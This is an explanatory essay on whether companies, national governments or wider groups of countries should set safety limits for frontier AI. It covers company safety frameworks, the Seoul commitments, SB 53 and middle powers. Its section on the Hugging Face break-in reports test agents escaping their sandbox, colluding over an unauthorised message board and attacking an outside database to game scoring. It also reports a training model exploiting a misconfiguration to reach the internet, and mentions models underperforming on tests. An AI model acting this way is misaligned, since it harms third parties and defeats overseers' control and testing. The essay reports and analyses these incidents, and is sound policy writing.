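# Who should set the safety limits for AI: companies, national governments or a wider group of countries

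## What a safety limit is and who can set one

A safety limit for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that forbids building, releasing or using an AI system unless stated conditions are met. Governments and companies began to discuss such rules seriously in the 2020s, after developers released general-purpose models that can write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks with little help. The same abilities could help a criminal attack a hospital's computers or a terrorist handle a pathogen, and some researchers fear that future systems could escape their developers' control. A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, but a serious failure could harm people in any country.

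At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union (EU) signed a ministerial statement on AI safety and 16 developers signed voluntary commitments, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts. The developers promised to set out the thresholds at which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable. Neither document named a threshold, and according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody has since published a set that all sides accept.

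### The terms of the dispute

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Lawmakers want a firmer definition. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed figure for computing power. That definition is closer to what people mean by the word, but probably harder to apply in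 court.

A *capability threshold* is a level of measured ability that triggers extra duties or a halt. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, set a "High" threshold for hacking in its 2025 policy. A model reaches it if it can automate either a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws (wording reproduced in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). The developer may still release such a model if it adds adequate safeguards. A rule that bars release at "High" without those safeguards is an example of a safety limit.

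A *red line* is a safety limit with no exceptions. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, the practice of rating citizens on their general behaviour. The same law restricts biometric identification but lets police use it for a short list of crimes (Klein and Patrick, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Because of that exception, this restriction is an ordinary limit rather than a red line.

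A rule is *binding* if it imposes a legal duty and a penalty for breaking it. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but SB 53 is binding. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how they manage dangerous capabilities, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A binding rule isn't necessarily stricter than a voluntary one, though a company can abandon a voluntary rule whenever it chooses.

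### Building, releasing and using

Limits can apply at three points in a model's life, and different people control each point.

A limit on development stops a training run or allows it only under certain conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a limit, under which governments would let companies gather the concentrations of computing power that frontier training needs only if the companies accept oversight. Only the developer itself, or a state with power over the developer, its data centres or its chip supply, can impose a limit of this kind.

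Release is more a matter of degree. A developer can keep a model in-house, offer it to vetted customers, sell access to the public over the internet, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Anterola and colleagues give each choice a multiplier for the harm that AI adds, with public access set at 1. Vetted access has a lower multiplier, and open weights can have a higher one because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. A country with a large market can ban the sale of a model there, but that ban doesn't stop the developer from releasing it in a neighboring country.

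Rules about release also miss what happens before it. Developers often use their newest systems inside the company first, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies make those internal decisions than about public launches. A model could also escape its developer's control before any launch, even during training.

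Limits on use apply to the hospital, bank, police force or private person using the model, and every government can impose them within its own borders. There is a reasonable case for placing much of the authority at the point of use. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the developer is too far from the circumstances to decide whether a particular business action should go ahead, though it keeps the developer as the first line of defence against catastrophe. But limits on use take effect only after training, when the model already has its abilities and passes them on to every product built on it. A ban on misuse in one country also does not restrain an attacker who uses the same model from another.

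### Five decisions inside one limit

Setting a safety limit takes at least five steps. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, someone has to choose a measurable threshold to represent that risk, and someone has to test the model against it. If the model crosses the threshold, someone has to order the developer to stop, and someone has to punish the developer if it doesn't.

An invented example helps to keep these apart. Suppose that without a certain model, the chance in any year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000. With the model on general sale, the chance is 1 in 1,000. (Neither figure is an estimate of anything real.)

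Figures like these come from multiplication. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. Say that somebody attempts such an attack once every ten years, and that the model raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100:

- without the model: 0.1 attempts a year × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000
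- with the model: 0.1 attempts a year × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

The developer is well placed to measure the change in the chance of success because it has the model, staff who know how to get the most out of it, and the means to compare volunteers who use it with volunteers who don't. It knows much less about how many people are trying. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their systems can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on hostile groups. For the sake of argument, we can still assume that the company has measured the whole rise correctly.

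If each attack kills 1,000 people, the invented model raises expected deaths from 0.1 to 1 a year. A company could fairly say that the model adds less than one expected death a year and will save far more lives by speeding up medical research. A regulator of industrial hazards would probably be alarmed by the same figures. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which a British authority treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. A Swiss authority sets the equivalent limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion. The two limits differ by a factor of 100,000, and the invented model exceeds both by adding a yearly chance of 9 in 10,000.

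The parties disagree about whether a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand separate ones, what benefits can offset them, and whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one when the figures are uncertain. None of them has made a measurement error, and better measurement would not end the disagreement. The wording also affects how serious the rise seems, since "ten times as likely" and "up by 0.09 percentage points" are both true. Koessler and colleagues recommend the absolute figure, arguing that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

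A company can be the best judge of how large an increase in risk is without having any special claim to decide whether people should accept it. It also has a stake in the decision, since it earns the revenue and the victims need not be its customers. Most other industries have reached the same conclusion. In American aviation, the regulator, not the aircraft maker, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, at less than one per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) uses that precedent to argue that regulators should set the tolerable level of AI risk through democratic processes, and Koessler and colleagues likewise call regulators "the most legitimate actors" for the task. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

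The company knows more than anyone about the benefits of its model and the cost of making it safer, and both should inform the limit. Where no regulator has acted, the company also has to choose a limit itself, because any decision to release a model with a given set of safeguards accepts some level of risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. These are good reasons for companies to give evidence and to state openly how much risk they will tolerate, but not for them to have the final say. The regulator's claim is also incomplete, because an American agency answers to Americans and the hypothetical attack could happen in Lagos or Lyon. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* adds that damage a rich country could afford to repair may be a catastrophe for a poorer one.

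Choosing the threshold looks more technical, but in practice it rests heavily on expert judgment. Suppose that a legitimate authority accepts a yearly chance of 2 in 10,000. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the authority needs a stand-in. If there is one attempt every ten years, the limit allows at most one attempt in 500 to succeed, and experts have to say what test result corresponds to that. They might choose a fixed series of laboratory tasks and set the threshold at the point where untrained volunteers complete a fifth of them with the model's help. If attempts later become ten times as common, that threshold is far too loose, even though the model has not changed. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological risk and concluded that the public evidence was too thin. Whoever controls this step can quietly undo a strict decision about acceptable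 risk by choosing an easy test.

Companies' safety tests can be hard to trust. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often rely on private tests that outsiders cannot check, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a firm limit gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. They suggest splitting the work so that one group of assessors judges how much the model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, another judges how much it helps with release, and no group sees the combined estimate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the American and British government institutes that test models before release as sources of guidance on whose evaluations to trust. Outside testers also need access to the model, which the developer can refuse unless a law requires it.

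Suppose the volunteers complete a third of the tasks. Someone must then keep the model off the market, and the tester usually can't. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with no structure to connect them. Independent evaluators can warn. A chief executive can halt only their own company's model, and a government can halt only the companies within its reach. An order to stop must also come in time, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

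SB 53 divides the five decisions in an unusual way. California has taken the power to punish and part of the decision about acceptable risk, but has left the choice of thresholds largely to the companies. The state can fine a developer for breaking its safety framework, but the developer writes that framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an event but doesn't put a number on the probability. The invented attack would kill twenty times as many people as the definition requires, but a reader still could not tell from the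 definition whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of that attack is too high.

### Middle powers

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Those among them that still have some influence are usually called *middle powers*, though scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. Their criteria include military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, and how a country's own diplomats describe it. Writers on AI have used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

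*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power by its position rather than its wealth. Such a jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model where it is created, but its market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. The definition includes the EU as a bloc, as well as Kenya and Nigeria, which a test of economic advancement would exclude and which are drafting demanding rules for AI providers.

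France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and on outside estimates of computing power neither company had done so by 30 July 2026. One larger training run could therefore move France out of the category, even if its market and diplomacy stayed the same. Britain, which Schwab and colleagues include, is arguably another awkward case because Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to an American company.

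Of the five decisions, a middle power can make the one about how much risk is acceptable for its own population. It can also set up a body to test models, and it can punish companies that break its rules when selling there. It cannot order a halt to training in California or Hangzhou. Countries that want a say in that decision need either leverage over the developers or an agreement with the governments that host them. Such an agreement would not require a single world regulator. Klein and Patrick expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions, some open to every state and others limited to small groups.

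There are three positions on who should set the limits. The first is that companies should, because they know the models best and can change a rule faster than any legislature. The second is that the governments of the countries where the developers are based should, because only those governments can compel a developer to stop. The third is that a wider group of countries, including middle powers, should share in the decision, because their populations also bear the risk.

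## Limits that AI companies set for themselves

Companies wrote safety limits for frontier models before any legislature did. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. California, New York and the EU now require large developers to publish safety frameworks of this kind, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in all three places built on the companies' policies.

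### From a named danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a plain if-then rule. It tracks AI's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. An ability makes the list only if OpenAI can test for it and it could plausibly lead to a severe harm that was not possible with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe.

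OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability it tracks. A model reaches the upper threshold for hacking, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI tests for these abilities during development and again before release. The testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that underperforms would pass a test it should fail.

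The safeguards depend on which threshold a model reaches. At the lower threshold, "High", OpenAI must protect the model against theft and guard against misuse before launch. At "Critical", it needs safeguards even during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, so if a model reached "Critical", the framework required the company to halt further development until it had.

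The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, then recommends what to do. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so the person who can waive the limit may also be the one who most wants to launch the model. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

Anthropic has moved away from the if-then form. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has a table of thresholds that lists, for each one, the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself and those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its present ones, but it recommends stricter security for the whole industry, good enough that even a well-funded team would probably fail to steal or misuse the model. Anthropic states that it cannot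 promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission. The board can change the policy itself after consulting the trust. Outside reviewers must examine a risk report if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning but can't stop a launch.

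Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 the company added a set of lower, "tracked" levels. An internal body must approve a written safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly, according to a summary by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It is less clear how independent that body is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April text, calls the framework's governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment.

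### What the companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each promised to publish a safety framework, as three companies had already done, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

Many of the companies kept the promise to publish. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve explain how the company will update the policy, but only eight contain conditions for halting development. Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, are not among the twelve. OpenAI (2025) reported before the Paris summit that it remained committed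 to its promises.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best available check on the quality of these limits. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and severely criticizes the industry, but the panel assigned the grades. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The other five received a D or lower, including Fs for Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

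Companies have a worse record on the promise they made in Seoul to stop. That promise mattered most, because a company can publish a framework without giving anything up. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if they came close to a red line. Some now make restraint depend on what competitors do. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that in 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

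### Why leave the limits to the companies

An AI developer has evidence that nobody else can get in time. It sees how a model behaves in training, months before the public has access, and can change a rule the same day. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities and extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with software tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI has since built a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes. No legislature can respond that quickly, and a regulator would need staff at the company to come close.

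Companies can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it rejected the Pentagon's terms for using its models. If only the state sets safety limits, it can loosen them for its own army or police. Anyone who fears that more than a careless company has a reason to want companies to set some of the limits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by publishing its safety methods for others to copy and by adopting good practices that attract staff and customers, whom rivals then try to win back. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice decided their choice, and reports that those companies soon take an interest in it. Amodei has a stake in this argument, but it fits fairly well with the spread of safety frameworks from one company in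 2023 to at least twelve. The Seoul summit and the new laws also encouraged that spread.

Companies still know more about their models than anyone else, which supports giving them a large role in setting limits. But this argument has weakened as the models have improved, because a developer may know too little to say whether it has reached its own limit. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

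### Why a company may break its own limit

People outside the company carry much of the risk but have no vote in its decisions. Competition makes this worse. Suppose that companies A and B have each finished a new model and can either release it now or spend six months making it safer. The invented figures below give each company's profit and the expected damage to outsiders, in billions of dollars.

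| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 6, B earns 6, damage 0 | A earns 1, B earns 9, damage 5 |
| A releases now | A earns 9, B earns 1, damage 5 | A earns 3, B earns 3, damage 10 |

If company B waits, company A earns 6 by waiting and 9 by releasing. If B releases, A earns 1 by waiting and 3 by releasing. A earns more by releasing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both release and earn 3 each when they could have earned 6 each by waiting. Outsiders suffer damage of 10, which appears in neither company's accounts. The overall result is a loss of 4, compared with a gain of 12 if both had waited.

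Now suppose that someone can fine each company 4 for releasing early. Company A then earns 5 by releasing if B waits and loses 1 by releasing if B also releases, so A does better by waiting in either case. The same is true of B, so both wait, nobody pays the fine, and the companies earn more than they would without the rule. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law that requires it to wait, even if it would not wait on its own.

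In effect, Amodei argues that the table omits a reward for restraint. If waiting brought a company more than 3 in talent, customers and reputation, it would wait whatever its rival did. Nobody has measured that reward, and it probably varies a lot between decisions.

A conditional promise could work too. If A can match B's move at once, B gets 6 by waiting and 3 by going ahead, so B will wait. But A has to be able to see what B does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its own pause in 2026 hurt its competitive position and was made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

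A company can change its own rules even without pressure from a rival. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse and then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. That is a sensible reason, and the risk was small, but a company bound by a government's deadline could not extend it on its own, however good its argument.

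A change Anthropic made in July 2026 may matter more. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as crossed if AI models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if their help doubles the pace of progress. In July it clarified that progress must be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace of earlier years and the pace it would expect without AI's help. If progress would otherwise be slowing, AI could double its pace and still leave the company below the threshold. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at a steady rate rather than accelerate out of control. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*), so the stricter comparison could soon decide whether the threshold counts as crossed.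 Outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision improves a threshold or postpones it. The Financial Times also reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, and to pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version in which this commitment is no longer unconditional.

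The stated reason is close to the argument of the table. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful one stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The careful one also can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

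Anthropic's policy still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their standard. The policy makes no promise to delay if a careless rival is level or ahead. A limit would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation, which is also the one its critics fear.

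The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected on his blog, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that people had relied on Anthropic's old promise when making important decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the experts behind the AI Safety Index, accused the industry of planning to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe. Russell's charge goes further than Anthropic's text, which requires the company to explain publicly why the benefits of its models justify the risks, though this is much weaker than a requirement to stop.

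The February decision showed that a company can withdraw its central limit without anyone else's consent, but Anthropic has continued to hold back in some cases. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution Anthropic thinks is right than it will practise alone.

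### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, with their usual guardrails removed. The models cheated, escaping from the test environment and breaking into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*). METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI had thought the agents were isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

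A safety framework relies on tests to reveal danger before it reaches anyone, but in this case a test caused the harm. A rule about public release would not have helped Hugging Face, which had no part in the decision to run the test. OpenAI was also wrong about what its own agents could reach, so it lacked the knowledge that is supposed to justify company control. This does not prove that a government would have done better, since an inspector who relied on OpenAI's description of the test environment could have made the same mistake.

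Outsiders learn that an AI model has misbehaved only when a company chooses to report it or someone else notices. In September OpenAI published rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six incidents it had not reported before, one of them from October 2025. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

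OpenAI accepted delays and higher computing costs in response to the break-in. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security standards, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after those two weeks. New monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

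Astra then became the first real test of the "Critical" rule. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the hacking threshold. The 2025 framework required a halt until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified them, and by 11 September customers were using Astra so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

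The framework led OpenAI to slow down and add protections before the launch. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also announced in August, when Astra was already near the threshold, that it was rewriting the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

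The second pause began on 20 September, after an automated monitor caught a research model in training that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*) and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. It later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

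OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs while its rivals kept working, so competition does not rule out restraint. The payoff table alone would give no reason to expect these pauses. However, both pauses were short, each followed a failure that OpenAI could hardly ignore, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. They are therefore poor evidence of what it would do if the danger were only a forecast and the remedy took a year.

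OpenAI's leaders also seem to have doubts about acting alone. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed common standards under which a developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate each time its models passed an agreed level of ability. They wrote that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but did not say who would enforce the standards. They prefer to measure ability by how well a model predicts text, and InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published for this measure.

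### Dissent inside the company

If nobody outside a company can verify its safety limits, its employees are often the only people who can report a breach. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

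The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone steal a model, and a safety researcher can mishandle them. But OpenAI wrote the confidentiality rules, investigated the alleged breach and imposed the penalty. Colleagues with something to report may well become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Anthropic's policy offers staff anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, which should help, though the company investigates the reports itself.

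Letting outside testers work inside the company is a partial remedy. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of testers but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

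## The argument for limits set by national law

OpenAI could have refused to let Apollo Research in, and it negotiated what Apollo may publish. A law could take both choices away from it. The argument for giving a government that power runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI exposes people to a risk of serious harm that they have not agreed to bear.
2. Anyone who decides to expose people to such a risk should have to answer to them.
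3. Only a state can bind every competing developer at once.
4. So the state should set the safety limit.

Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on development in Africa, defends the moral part of this argument in *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (Mail & Guardian). Ohemeng-Boamah wants democratic institutions, not the market alone, to decide which risks are acceptable.

### Risk without consent

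People bear many risks they never agreed to. No one consents to each lorry that passes their house, and a country would be worse off if a single objector could stop the lorries. So a lack of consent doesn't by itself justify a special limit. It may be enough to make careless companies pay for the damage they do. David Sacks, an investor who was the Trump administration's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, takes roughly this view. He wants product liability to discipline AI developers, rather than a system of official approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

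The Hugging Face break-in is an awkward case for this view. OpenAI's agents attacked an outsider, so the harm gave OpenAI's customers no direct reason to leave, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out. A court can award damages to the victim, but only after the harm has happened.

A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has assets of $100 billion and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $100 million, a thousandth of its assets. It would therefore save money by rejecting a $200 million safeguard that removes the whole risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected damage.

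Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from a lawsuit. That seems right, because a limit can prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit still gives companies a reason to guard against dangers that the limit's authors missed.

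### What officials know and how fast they act

Government officials usually know less about frontier models than the people who train them, but they can decide how much risk is acceptable without that knowledge, and they can hire specialists to run the tests. However, a law also has to define what it covers, and a commentary in Lawfare warns that the definitions in state and federal bills may not fit future models. For example, a law might cover only models that use more than a fixed amount of computing power. Anthropic expects that dangerous models will need less computing power over time, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If so, the law would gradually miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

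A more serious objection is that political institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Eleven weeks after Amodei called for oversight in September 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

A legislature can reduce the delay by writing a general duty into law and letting an agency set and revise the thresholds. The US government can also act quickly without a new law, as it did in June when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who call such action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.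 Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create a new expert agency.

An agency that can stop a training run needs supervision too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). An agency could abuse its power to block a model, for instance to punish a company that had annoyed the president. But courts can overturn an agency's order and voters can remove the government behind it, while the public has no comparable power over a company's internal safety panel.

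### Whom a state can bind

Companies have trouble restraining one another, even when they want to. Rivals that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked the US government to consider waivers (Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026)). On 29 September the leading American developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but a statute would bind companies whether or not they agreed to it.

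A limit set by American law would not bind companies in China. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of ability. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. No single state can therefore bind all the competitors. An American limit would still help against the race between American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart.

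If decision-makers should answer to the people they endanger, that is a problem for national governments too. Mail & Guardian readers in Africa can't vote in American elections, and Ohemeng-Boamah argues that countries which mostly use foreign models may suffer more than their share of fraud and cyberattacks. An American limit would give them some protection, because preventing a model from being trained prevents it from doing harm in any country. But an American agency might block a model that threatens American banks and approve one whose safeguards fail in Yoruba. The argument therefore gives a state a good claim to overrule a company but a much weaker one to decide for the rest of the world.

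### What California, New York and Illinois require

American states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

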